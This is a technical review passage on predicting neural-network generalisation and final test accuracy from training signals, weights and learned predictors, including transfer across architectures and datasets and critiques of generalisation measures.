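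Tuci and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. Under AdamW, across 36 combinations of learning rate, minibatch size and weight decay, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so sharper networks tended to generalise better, contrary to the usual expectation. Smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimisers. The theory does not yet cover adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which the paper leaves to future work, so the AdamW result is purely empirical.

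### How far one example can move the predictions

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, returns to replacing one training example, but measures the effect on predictions, not weights. Suppose two runs differ in one example, and the distance between their predictions after step t is Dₜ. If each step satisfies

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜDₜ + bₜ

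then aₜ measures how much the step amplifies the existing difference, and bₜ is the new difference it adds. Unrolling this from D₀ = 0 gives an upper limit on the final distance, which Katende calls the stability certificate. If b is 0.01 at every step, the certificate settles at 0.02 when a is 0.5 and reaches 0.5 after 50 steps when a is 1. When a is 1.1, it reaches 11.6. The expected gap is at most a constant times the certificate for the worst possible replacement.

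Katende also proves that a model with a large certificate can generalise well. Some linear models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Replacing one training example can change their predictions a lot, but mostly for inputs that rarely occur, so the average test error barely changes.

The experiments use only synthetic linear regression, with 256 training examples and 512 weights. Raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.40 increased the certificate eightfold, from 0.0056 to 0.0448, while the test error rose only from 0.060443 to 0.060453. Adam gave a much larger certificate and test error than gradient descent, but Katende tried it with a single untuned step size. Shuffling the labels changed neither the certificate nor the test error.

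This last result probably occurred because the models had learned little. The reported figures for gradient descent imply a final training error of about 0.065, slightly above the test error and close to the variance of the noise in the data (0.0625). A model with twice as many weights as examples could have reached zero training error. These runs therefore do not test the certificate on models that fit their training data exactly, the paper's subject.

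### What the measurements need

Engineers can compute the main quantity in each of these bounds from the training data, but not all the constants. The constant γ depends on the population gradient, and the data-dependence term depends on how the training path would vary across other training sets.

| Quantity | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|
| C (Fu and colleagues) | Gradients of a random subset of training examples, once per epoch |
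| Γ (Chen and colleagues) | Gradient lengths of the individual training examples at many points during training |
| Dimension or tree length of the path | Thousands of saved copies of the weights and the distances between them |
| Sharpness dimension | An estimate of all the Hessian's eigenvalues near the end of training |
| Stability certificate | In Katende's tests, a second training run with one example replaced |

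C is the easiest to compute, because most of the training record it uses exists anyway. Measuring the path of a large network is much harder. Saving GPT-2's weights at 5,000 steps would take about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes per weight, and there would be about 12.5 million pairs of points to compare.

Computing the sharpness dimension doesn't require saving the training path, but GPT-2's Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Tuci and colleagues therefore estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues from its products with random vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. For the small perceptron, they used 500 sequences of 100 products, or 50,000 in total. Training for 250 epochs with minibatches of 256 images takes about 58,600 steps, so the estimate can require more computation than the training run.

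## Predictors learned from many finished runs, and their transfer to new architectures and datasets

TSE, gradient disparity, GWA and the path bounds each summarize a training run with one formula, based on an argument about how networks learn. A predictor fitted to finished runs with known test accuracies needs no such formula and can combine many signals that are weak on their own.

Gathering finished runs takes little extra work if a large collection already exists from earlier projects. But a predictor fitted to those runs helps an engineer with a new architecture or dataset only if it still works on the new runs.

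### Extending a run's own learning curve

The oldest methods extend a run's learning curve, usually its validation accuracy after each epoch, to the end of training. As Naik and colleagues describe it, a 2015 method by Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter fits a weighted mixture of standard curve shapes to the scores so far and stops the run if the extended curve is unlikely to beat the best earlier run. One simple shape is a − b/t, where t is the epoch. If validation accuracy is 50% after the first epoch and 70% after the second, then a = 90 and b = 40, so the forecast is 80% after epoch 4 and 88% after epoch 20.

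Accuracy curves often jump when the learning rate is lowered, and a smooth curve fitted to the early epochs cannot predict these jumps. Later methods therefore learn from other runs. LCNet, a 2017 method by Klein, Falkner, Springenberg and Hutter, uses a neural network to learn how curves vary across hyperparameter settings, and predicts a range of likely outcomes. Baker, Gupta, Raskar and Naik predicted final accuracy from the early validation scores, the architecture and the hyperparameters. All these methods need validation scores from the run they are predicting, so they reduce computing time but still require held-out labels.

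Jiang, Pedapati and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Capacitance*, also use validation scores, but they plot them against neural capacitance instead of the epoch number. To compute it, they treat every weight as a node in a graph and link weights in neighbouring layers. The strength of a link is how much a small change in one weight changes the gradient of the other. Neural capacitance is the average incoming strength of all the weights, where each weight counts in proportion to its outgoing strength. They prove that, in a network with ReLU units, it falls to zero when training converges.

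The method fits a line to validation accuracy against capacitance over the first few epochs, and the forecast is the line's value at zero capacitance. If the capacitance is 4, 2 and 1 after the first three epochs and the validation accuracies are 70%, 80% and 85%, the forecast is 90%. Finding the capacitance of a whole network requires too much computation, so the method adds a few layers with fixed random weights on top and computes the capacitance only there.

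They adapted 17 networks pretrained on ImageNet to five datasets and, after five epochs, predicted how the networks would rank after 50. The Spearman correlations with the true ranking, with the best rival method's in parentheses, were 0.93 (0.86) on CIFAR-10, 0.77 (0.55) on CIFAR-100, 0.84 (0.74) on SVHN, 0.95 (0.57) on Fashion-MNIST and 0.74 (0.53) on a set of bird photographs. After ten epochs, the best validation score so far ranked the networks on CIFAR-100 as well as their method did.

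Neural capacitance reaches zero whenever training converges, even if the labels are random, so by itself it contains no information about accuracy. That information comes from validation scores, which Jiang, Pedapati and colleagues computed on 15,000 held-out images per dataset. Their method extrapolates learning curves using a better measure of training progress.

### Reading only the final weights

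Unterthiner and colleagues predicted test accuracy without using the learning curve or any images. They trained one small convolutional network, with 4,970 weights, about 30,000 times on each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each run lasted 86 epochs, with the optimiser, learning rate, starting weights, activation function, dropout rate, weight penalty and share of the training data chosen at random.

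For each of the four layers, they summarised the weights by seven numbers: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. They did the same for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, which gave 56 numbers per network. Their best predictor used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts networks by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the largest bias in the last layer is above 0.1, and predicts the average accuracy of the networks that end up in the same branch. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. (On greyscale CIFAR-10, the question about the bias perfectly separated the successful networks from the failures among those trained with Adam or a similar optimiser.)

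The R-squared was 0.984 on greyscale CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on the other three datasets. A predictor that used only the seven hyperparameters reached 0.934 on CIFAR-10, so most of the variation was predictable before training began. The networks were also too small to overfit, and the best reached 56% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10. Training and test accuracy hardly differed, so the trees may have learned to predict training accuracy.

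Unterthiner and colleagues then applied each predictor to the other three datasets without refitting it. The Kendall correlations between predicted and true accuracy were 0.85 to 0.93 on the dataset each predictor was fitted to and 0.60 to 0.80 on the others. A correlation of 0.60 means the predictor ranks 80% of pairs of networks in the right order.

The predictor was also tested on 216 ResNets with 32 layers, trained on colour CIFAR-10 by another group. These networks have far more weights and can overfit. The predictor used only the 14 statistics of the final layer, because these can be computed for any architecture. Its correlations with test accuracy were 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for networks of three widths. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64, so training accuracy is a much better predictor when the training record is available.

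Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, also use only the weights, but apply a formula instead of fitting a predictor. For each layer, they multiply the weight matrix by its transpose and compute the eigenvalues. In the tail, the number of eigenvalues of size λ typically falls off as λ^−α, and they estimate α for each layer. Their score is the average over layers of α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, and a lower score predicts a better network. Computing the score requires no held-out labels, and they checked it against published test accuracies of public models.

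Among 19 ResNets trained on ImageNet-1k, the score had a Kendall correlation of magnitude 0.89 with the published results, and it ordered a separate group of five ResNets perfectly. But the networks in such a series differ mostly in depth, and deeper ResNets are usually more accurate, so counting layers would also order the five correctly.

### Predicting the gap from which units behave alike

Corneanu, Escalera and Martinez (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, pass the training images through a trained network and correlate the outputs of every pair of units. They link the most similar pairs, then gradually loosen the threshold to link more. As links are added, closed loops appear and later fill in. The paper summarises the network with two averages over all the loops, the "life", which is the range of thresholds over which a loop lasts, and the "midlife", which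 is the middle of that range. A loop that appears at 0.2 and fills in at 0.6 has a life of 0.4 and a midlife of 0.4.

Corneanu and colleagues then fit a linear formula that predicts the generalisation gap from the two averages, and subtract the predicted gap from the training accuracy. Predicting a new network's accuracy requires no test images, but fitting the formula requires runs whose gaps are known. They also used held-out images during training, cutting the learning rate whenever performance on those images stopped improving.

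On four image-classification datasets, the estimated test accuracy was off by 8.45 points on average when one result was left out at a time. When a whole dataset was left out, the average error ranged from 4.79 to 22.46 points depending on the network and dataset, with a mean of 10.5. The paper describes these estimates as being as accurate as those from a labelled test set, which is true only if the test set is tiny. For a network that is right 70% of the time, a random test set of 20 images gives an average error of about 8 points.

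Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, note that the time needed for the topological computation usually grows faster than the cube of the number of units, which makes it too slow for modern networks. They therefore repeatedly sample units and combine the results. On 96 CIFAR-10 networks and 54 SVHN networks from a public competition, linear predictors fitted to known generalization gaps were competitive with the winning entries. In their plots, the networks clustered by depth, so the loops partly reflect the architecture.

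### Predicting a run from its first five epochs

Naik and colleagues built the largest collection of runs with recorded training dynamics described here, and they predict each run without using its validation scores. They trained about 4,000 networks for each combination of two datasets (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST) and three architectures (ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a perceptron with two hidden layers). Each run lasted 15 epochs and had its own learning rate, minibatch size and weight decay. Some also used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of each minibatch.

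They drew the first settings at random from wide ranges. They then estimated from the results which settings lay near the border between success and failure, and drew about half of the remaining settings from that region. A run counts as a failure if its loss diverges or its final accuracy is below a fixed threshold, which is 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Of the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, 37% failed.

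The recorded signals were:

- The training loss and training accuracy in each epoch.
- The gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For up to 200,000 randomly chosen weights, the software records the gradient on up to 40 minibatches per epoch. For each weight, it divides the absolute value of the average gradient by the standard deviation, and then averages over the weights. A weight whose gradient averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.2. Mahsereci and colleagues' stopping rule compares the same two quantities.
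- Weight-norm growth, the relative change in the length of the weight vector since the start of training. If the length goes from 50 to 60, the growth is 0.2.
- Activation saturation, the share of activations in the last hidden layer that are zero or negative. The software measures it once, in the second epoch.

The software summarizes each of the first four curves with ten numbers, such as its first and last values, mean, slope, area and number of changes of direction. With the saturation value and the four hyperparameters, this gives about 45 numbers per run, from which gradient-boosted trees predict the final test accuracy. Before fitting anything, Naik and colleagues set aside 20% of the settings in each group of runs and used these only once, for the final evaluation. The table shows how well the predictions matched the true accuracies. It leaves out runs whose loss diverged, since they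 have no final accuracy.

| Runs | Mean error after 1 epoch (points) | Mean error after 5 epochs (points) | R-squared after 1 epoch | R-squared after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.54 | 3.23 | 0.941 | 0.964 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 5.92 | 3.47 | 0.899 | 0.956 |
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 6.56 | 3.83 | 0.844 | 0.923 |
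| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 6.07 | 2.89 | 0.877 | 0.948 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 3.38 | 1.61 | 0.915 | 0.982 |

The trees predict well after one epoch because the training losses of the best and worst runs have separated by then. A linear model with the same inputs did worse, with an R-squared of 0.80 after one epoch and only 0.90 after five for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A small neural network did as well as the trees, so the choice of predictor matters little as long as it can fit nonlinear relationships.

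### What the settings, curves and gradients each contribute

These results come partly from the hyperparameters, not only from the training dynamics. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a predictor that used only the loss and accuracy curves was off by about 7.5 points after five epochs. Adding the four hyperparameters cut the error to about 4.0 points. The hyperparameters are set before training starts, and in Unterthiner and colleagues' collection they explained over 90% of the variance in accuracy on their own.

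To measure how much the gradient and weight signals contribute, Naik and colleagues left out the hyperparameters and compared predictors with and without the signals on the same data splits. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the signals lowered the mean error by 2.62 points and raised R-squared by 0.060. They helped in all six groups of runs, but raised R-squared by only 0.0046 for the perceptron on Fashion-MNIST, where the curves alone were nearly sufficient.

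They also shuffled one input at a time among the runs and measured how much the predictions got worse. By this test, the most important input was the change in training accuracy over the five epochs. Weight-norm growth and the latest signal-to-noise ratio mattered more than most summaries of the loss, and saturation mattered little. The learning rate and minibatch size also ranked low, which seems to contradict the large gain from adding them. Naik and colleagues suggest that the full set of curve summaries already contains most of the information in these settings, so the trees don't need them.

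An engineer who logs only the loss and accuracy can get most of the benefit by also giving the predictor each run's settings, which takes no extra computation. The gradient signals are worth adding when the settings are unknown or when runs with similar settings turn out differently.

### Why the ranking transfers better than the percentage

Naik and colleagues applied each predictor to the other five groups of runs without refitting it. The table shows ten of the thirty results and, for comparison, the mean error of a predictor fitted to the target runs. The last column comes from a second model, fitted to predict whether a run would end in the better half of its group.

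| Fitted on | Applied to | Mean error | Error if fitted on the target | Spearman | ROC-AUC, better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.11 | 3.23 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.82 | 3.47 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 9.44 | 0.95 | 0.604 | 0.716 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 8.02 | 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.886 |
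| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 18.35 | 3.23 | 0.859 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 9.10 | 1.61 | 0.944 | 0.980 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 31.30 | 3.83 | 0.519 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.69 | 3.23 | 0.827 | 0.941 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10.65 | 3.47 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
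| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 33.59 | 2.89 | 0.436 | 0.938 |

Transfer between the two convolutional networks works well in both directions. The errors roughly double at most, and the ranking hardly suffers. Transfer to another dataset mostly damages the estimated percentages. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a predictor uses only the training loss after five epochs, and the runs on CIFAR-10 led to the rule

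accuracy = 90 − 30 × loss

Applied to three runs on Fashion-MNIST, the rule gives:

| Run | Loss after 5 epochs | Forecast (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 81 | 91 |
| B | 0.5 | 75 | 89 |
| C | 0.9 | 63 | 84 |

The order is right, but the forecasts are 15 points too low on average. The order transfers if a lower loss goes with a higher accuracy on both datasets, but the percentages transfer only if a given loss, such as 0.5, also corresponds to the same accuracy on both. There is no reason to expect that, since Fashion-MNIST is the easier dataset.

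If the predictor ranks runs well, the level of its forecasts is easy to correct. Suppose the engineer measures the test accuracy of runs A and C. Their forecasts differ by 18 points and their true accuracies by 7, and rescaling the forecasts to match gives 88.7% for B, close to the true 89%. This requires held-out labels from the new dataset, but only enough to score a few runs.

Errors are much larger when predictors are transferred from CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST than in the opposite direction. This may be partly because boosted trees rarely predict values far outside the range they were fitted to, and the CIFAR-10 runs include few or no accuracies as high as those of a good Fashion-MNIST run. For ResNet-18, the median final accuracy was 66.8% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST. These medians differ by 21.8 points but the error is 31.3, so the higher accuracies on Fashion-MNIST are not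 the whole explanation.

Transfer can also make the ranking less accurate. The Spearman correlation for ResNet-18 from CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST is only 0.519, although the separate model identifies the better half well. A forecast that put every run in the correct half but ordered the runs randomly within each half would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Three of the six transfers that change only the dataset fall below that value. A transferred predictor can therefore identify runs to abandon, but in half of these cases it is a poor guide to which remaining run is best. The same problem affects single signals, such as Jithendrakumar's jump count, whose correlation with accuracy is much weaker across four benchmarks than within one.

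The weakest transfer between architectures is from ResNet-18 to the perceptron on CIFAR-10, with a Spearman correlation of 0.604. The same transfer works well on Fashion-MNIST, and a predictor fitted on the small convolutional network ranks perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 well, so neither the perceptron nor the dataset alone explains the weak result. Naik and colleagues have no confirmed explanation, but they suspect that the low accuracy the perceptron can reach on CIFAR-10 plays a part.

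The hyperparameters are another possible cause. Their ranges differed between architectures, and a learning rate that makes a ResNet-18 fail may work well for a perceptron. A predictor that has learned to associate that learning rate with failure would rank perceptrons wrongly. Refitting the predictors without the hyperparameters and repeating the transfers would test this.

### Runs that collapse later, and neighbours in the test set

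The largest errors come from runs that look reasonable for five epochs and then either stall just below the threshold for success or fall to chance level. For some of these, the predictor forecast accuracies of up to 45%. A predictor given only the first five epochs cannot predict a collapse in the ninth unless those epochs contain some sign of it.

Among 782 ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 that were still active after five epochs, 289 later failed. The predictor flagged 270 of these, along with about 12 runs that would have succeeded. Stopping every flagged run at that point would have saved about a quarter of all the epochs. Naik and colleagues recommend against stopping runs automatically and suggest that a person decide, using the forecast as one input.

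The reserved 20% of settings may also be an easier test than it looks. The second round of sampling drew many settings from a small region near the border between success and failure. With about 3,200 runs for fitting and only four hyperparameters, a reserved run probably has settings similar to those of some runs used for fitting, so their outcomes predict its own well. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it may explain part of the strong result after one epoch.

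Unterthiner and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem in a 2019 study by Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, which predicted the generalisation gap from the distances between training images and the boundaries between classes. That study trained three networks with each group of settings, and some of the three could be used to fit the predictor while others were used to test it. Networks that differed only in their random seed had almost the same gap, with a variance of about 0.00001, compared with 0.001 among all the networks. A predictor could therefore score well by matching a test network to a near-copy in the fitting data. Naik and colleagues avoided this by training each group of settings only once, but they therefore could not measure how much accuracy varies by chance between runs with the same settings. That variation limits how accurate any forecast could be.

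The runs are also short and the networks small by current standards. Each run lasts only 15 epochs, so the five observed epochs are a third of the training. Naik and colleagues did not vary the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule, and they trained no transformers or other large models. They also sampled near the border of failure, so the error rates would differ in an ordinary sweep, where fewer runs are close to failing.

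### Longer runs

*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) tested learned predictors on runs of 50 to 300 epochs from nine collections of networks, each with 147 to 2,560 members. Six collections contain small convolutional networks, two contain ResNet-18s of different widths, and one contains vision transformers. The datasets are CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

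With longer training, the ranking of networks by test accuracy has more time to change. Among 192 ResNet-18s trained on TinyImageNet for 100 epochs, the Kendall correlation between the current and final rankings was 0.814 at epoch 10 but 0.551 at epoch 50, so the earlier ranking matched the final one more closely.

Städeli and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate a sweep that ranks the networks every five epochs and stops the lowest-ranked. They compared the best surviving network with the best in the whole collection. In the six convolutional collections, ranking by current test accuracy left a gap of only 0.5 points, and the learned predictors could hardly improve on that. The table shows the average gap in the three ResNet-18 and transformer collections.

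| Ranking by | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Current test accuracy | 6.4 |
| LCNet, using the accuracy curve | 2.5 |
| Boosted trees, using the accuracy and loss curves | 0.5 |
| Boosted trees, using statistics of the weights | 0.18 |
| Boosted trees, using both | 0.17 |

The weight statistics are much like those in Unterthiner and colleagues' study, but they come from a partly trained network. The trees that use only these statistics need no held-out scores from the new run, and they still did better than trees given its test accuracy after every epoch. But Städeli and colleagues caution that the statistics may indicate the network's width. The ResNet-18s differ mainly in width, and on the CIFAR-10 collection the weight-based trees identified almost exactly the networks that would end up best. A predictor given only the widths might have done the same, and Städeli and colleagues recommend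 adding one as a baseline.

In this study, the authors fitted a separate predictor for each collection and tested it on other networks from the same collection, so the results don't show whether the predictors transfer. They do show that learned predictors can help over longer runs, at least when the networks in a sweep differ greatly.

### An experiment on transfer to long runs and modern networks

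Checking whether a predictor works on new datasets requires repeatedly fitting it on some datasets and testing it on others. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, did the equivalent with artificial tasks. They defined 13 families of mathematical functions, such as polynomials and solutions of differential equations, and trained 120 small networks on each family for up to 240 epochs. They then fitted their predictors to 1,000 runs from 12 families and tested them on the 13th, leaving out each family in turn.

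After 12 epochs, their best predictor from the training history reduced the average error by 30.3% (90% interval 15.8% to 39.4%) compared with using the current validation error as the forecast. After 48 epochs, a fifth of the way through the longest runs, the reduction was 0.8%, with an interval from −19.8% to 15.2%. The history was therefore useful only early on, before the validation error was informative about the final result. They also ran two smaller tests on image classification and found no advantage for the history, though they call this evidence weak.

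They compute their intervals by resampling the 13 families instead of the individual runs. This is the right choice because 120 networks that learn the same kind of function are not 120 independent tests of transfer. Similarly, Naik and colleagues' 23,788 runs cover only one pair of datasets, so they give very little information about how well a predictor would do on a third dataset.

An experiment with images could use eight datasets and six families of architecture, including ConvNeXts and vision transformers. With 30 groups of settings for each combination and two random seeds per group, there would be 2,880 runs. If each run takes 200 epochs, with a falling learning rate and data augmentation, the total is 576,000 epochs. Naik and colleagues' study used about 357,000, though epochs take more computation with larger networks and larger images. The analysis would leave out one dataset at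 a time and, separately, one family of architectures at a time. Both seeds of any group of settings would stay on the same side of the split.

The learned predictor would have to beat several simpler forecasts after, say, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the training schedule. One is a predictor that uses only the architecture and hyperparameters. Another is the summed training loss, which Ru and colleagues found to rank networks well in several search spaces without any fitting. A third is the alignment signal of Hölzl and colleagues, which they tested on two families of networks. The last is the validation accuracy at the same epoch, measured on a small held-out set.

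The experiment should score the predicted ranking and the predicted accuracy percentages separately. The ranking matters most among the runs an engineer might keep, so the rank correlation should also be computed on the better half of the runs alone for each dataset. To test the percentages, the analysis could measure the test accuracy of two, five or ten runs on the new dataset, rescale the forecasts as in the example with runs A and C, and record how quickly the error falls towards that of a predictor fitted on the new dataset as more runs are measured.

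Eight datasets are few, but enough to detect a consistent advantage. If the learned predictor were no better than the one that uses only the architecture and settings, each would have an even chance of doing better on any given dataset, and the learned predictor would do better on at least seven of the eight only about 3.5% of the time.

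## The case that measures taken from training are unreliable

Researchers usually test a new measure on networks they trained for the purpose, and it usually works on those networks. Other groups have since tested dozens of measures on thousands of networks, and some have proved that certain kinds of measure must fail. Their results are often discouraging, but most concern measures computed from a network's final weights, not from the record of its training.

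### Ten thousand networks, one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set has 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: minibatch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They repeated the experiment five times, and once on SVHN.

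A correlation over all the networks can mislead, as four invented networks show:

| Depth | Dropout | Measure | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so its Kendall correlation with the gap is 0.33. Jiang and colleagues also compute the correlation among networks that differ in only one setting, average it over all such groups, and then average over the settings. In the example, the correlation is 1 when only depth varies and -1 when only dropout varies, so the average is 0. The measure predicts the effect of depth but not of dropout. In the real set of networks, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362 over all networks but only 0.11 by the stricter method.

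Four of the measures come from the training process. Two count the steps needed to reach a given training loss, and two measure the variance of the gradients, called gradient noise. The table shows their Kendall correlations with the gap. A positive correlation means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have larger gaps.

| Setting that varies | Steps to loss 0.1 | Steps from 0.1 to 0.01 | Gradient noise after one epoch | Gradient noise at the end |
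|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch size | -0.664 | -0.151 | 0.071 | 0.452 |
| Dropout | -0.861 | -0.069 | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| Learning rate | -0.255 | -0.014 | 0.376 | 0.427 |
| Depth | 0.440 | 0.114 | -0.517 | 0.141 |
| Optimiser | -0.030 | 0.072 | 0.121 | 0.245 |
| Weight decay | -0.628 | -0.046 | 0.221 | 0.432 |
| Width | 0.043 | -0.021 | 0.037 | 0.230 |
| Average of the seven | -0.279 | -0.016 | 0.098 | 0.292 |
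| All networks together | -0.264 | -0.088 | 0.070 | 0.311 |

Networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps, the opposite of what theories of training speed suggest. Dropout and weight decay probably explain much of this, since both slow the fitting and narrow the gap. The number of steps also depends on the minibatch size, since a network trained on 32 images at a time takes four times as many steps per epoch as one trained on 128.

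The sign flips when only depth varies, because deeper networks tended to reach the loss sooner and generalise better. This agrees with the success of summed training losses in architecture search, while the results for dropout and weight decay support Lyle's caution about using speed to choose between training recipes.

Gradient noise at the end of training did better, with a positive correlation for every setting. Its average correlation was 0.292, which means it ordered about 65% of comparable pairs correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, which scored 0.256 on average and 0.438 over all networks. The best average in their main results was 0.516, for a sharpness measure based on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before training error reaches 10%.

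They also scored from 0 to 1 how much information a measure adds once any two of the settings are known. Gradient noise at the end of training scored 0.033, the number of steps to reach a loss of 0.1 scored 0.013, and the true gap with 5-point errors added scored 0.050.

Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its training loss reached about 0.01, because after a fixed number of epochs the loss itself could have predicted the generalisation gap. This made sense for explaining generalisation, but it removed the most successful estimator in the architecture-search tests, the latest training loss. Their results therefore cannot show how well training loss forecasts accuracy.

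### Every measure fails somewhere

An average can hide a complete failure in one part of the range, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) judge each measure by its worst result. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each.

Each comparison is between two combinations that differ in one setting, such as three blocks of layers against four. With ten seeds for each combination, there are 100 pairs of networks. Dziugaite and colleagues drop the pairs whose gaps differ by too little to distinguish from sampling error in the test set. They then compute the share of the remaining pairs that the measure ranks in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs with a clearer difference. A measure's final score is its highest error in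 any comparison.

Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it picked the wrong network every time. The failures followed a pattern:

- Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but some based on the size of the weights rose in shallow, narrow networks.
- Changes of depth defeated many measures in most comparisons. A few based on tolerance to noise in the weights did better, and nearly all the failures of one of these were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
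- Changes of width hardly affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons had differences large enough to judge, and every measure got some of those almost entirely wrong.

Scoring a measure by its worst case is harsh, because a measure that is right in 99% of the comparisons and always wrong in the rest gets the same score as one that is always wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the worst case as the start of an evaluation, then look for ranges in which a measure works. On SVHN alone, some measures did well in 90% of the comparisons.

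*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) applied four measures computed from the weight matrices to public collections of networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120. Several Spearman correlations with test accuracy or the generalization gap reached 0.9 or more when only the layer widths varied, but none exceeded 0.5 when the layer types varied. An engineer adjusting widths could use such a measure if it adds information beyond the widths, but someone choosing between layer types could not.

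None of the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested uses the losses or gradients recorded during training. They are based on the number of weights, the sizes of the weights, their distance from their starting values, the margins between class scores, or the network's tolerance to noise. Their failures are therefore not direct evidence against training signals, but some training signals would also do badly on the same test. Training speed would pick the wrong network in many pairs, whether one takes faster training to predict better or worse generalization, because its correlation with generalization had opposite signs for dropout and depth in the earlier comparison.

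### Changing the measure without changing the accuracy

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that measures of trained networks are fragile, meaning that a change in training that barely affects test error can greatly change the measure. One of their main examples is the path norm. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by the number of training examples and takes the square root. For a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, and one training example, this gives √(4 × 9) = 6. Multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten changes neither the path norm nor the function the chain computes.

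The path norm is a strong candidate, since in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues it correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, with three training recipes. The test-error curves remained similar, but the path norm behaved very differently:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows | Path norm after training accuracy reaches 100% |
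|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Falls steadily from about 100,000 | Slowly falls |
| Adam, 0.01 | Is much smaller, around 0.1, and has no steady trend | Rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold | Rises moderately |

The tenfold change in Adam's learning rate also reversed the path norm's trend as the share of wrong labels increased. Zhang and Louis suggest that the changes late in training happen because a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by making all its class scores larger, and Adam tends to do this more than gradient descent with momentum.

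Another example comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of bounds that apply to networks with random noise added to their weights. Zhang and Louis chose a version that researchers consider one of the most reliable:

√((‖w‖² / (4σ²) + log(n/δ) + 10) / n)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and σ is the largest amount of noise that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. This measure is less sensitive to the optimiser. But for ResNet-50 its values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although CIFAR-10 is much harder and the test errors were clearly different. The dataset affects the formula only through n, ‖w‖ and σ, so datasets with similar values for all three get similar scores.

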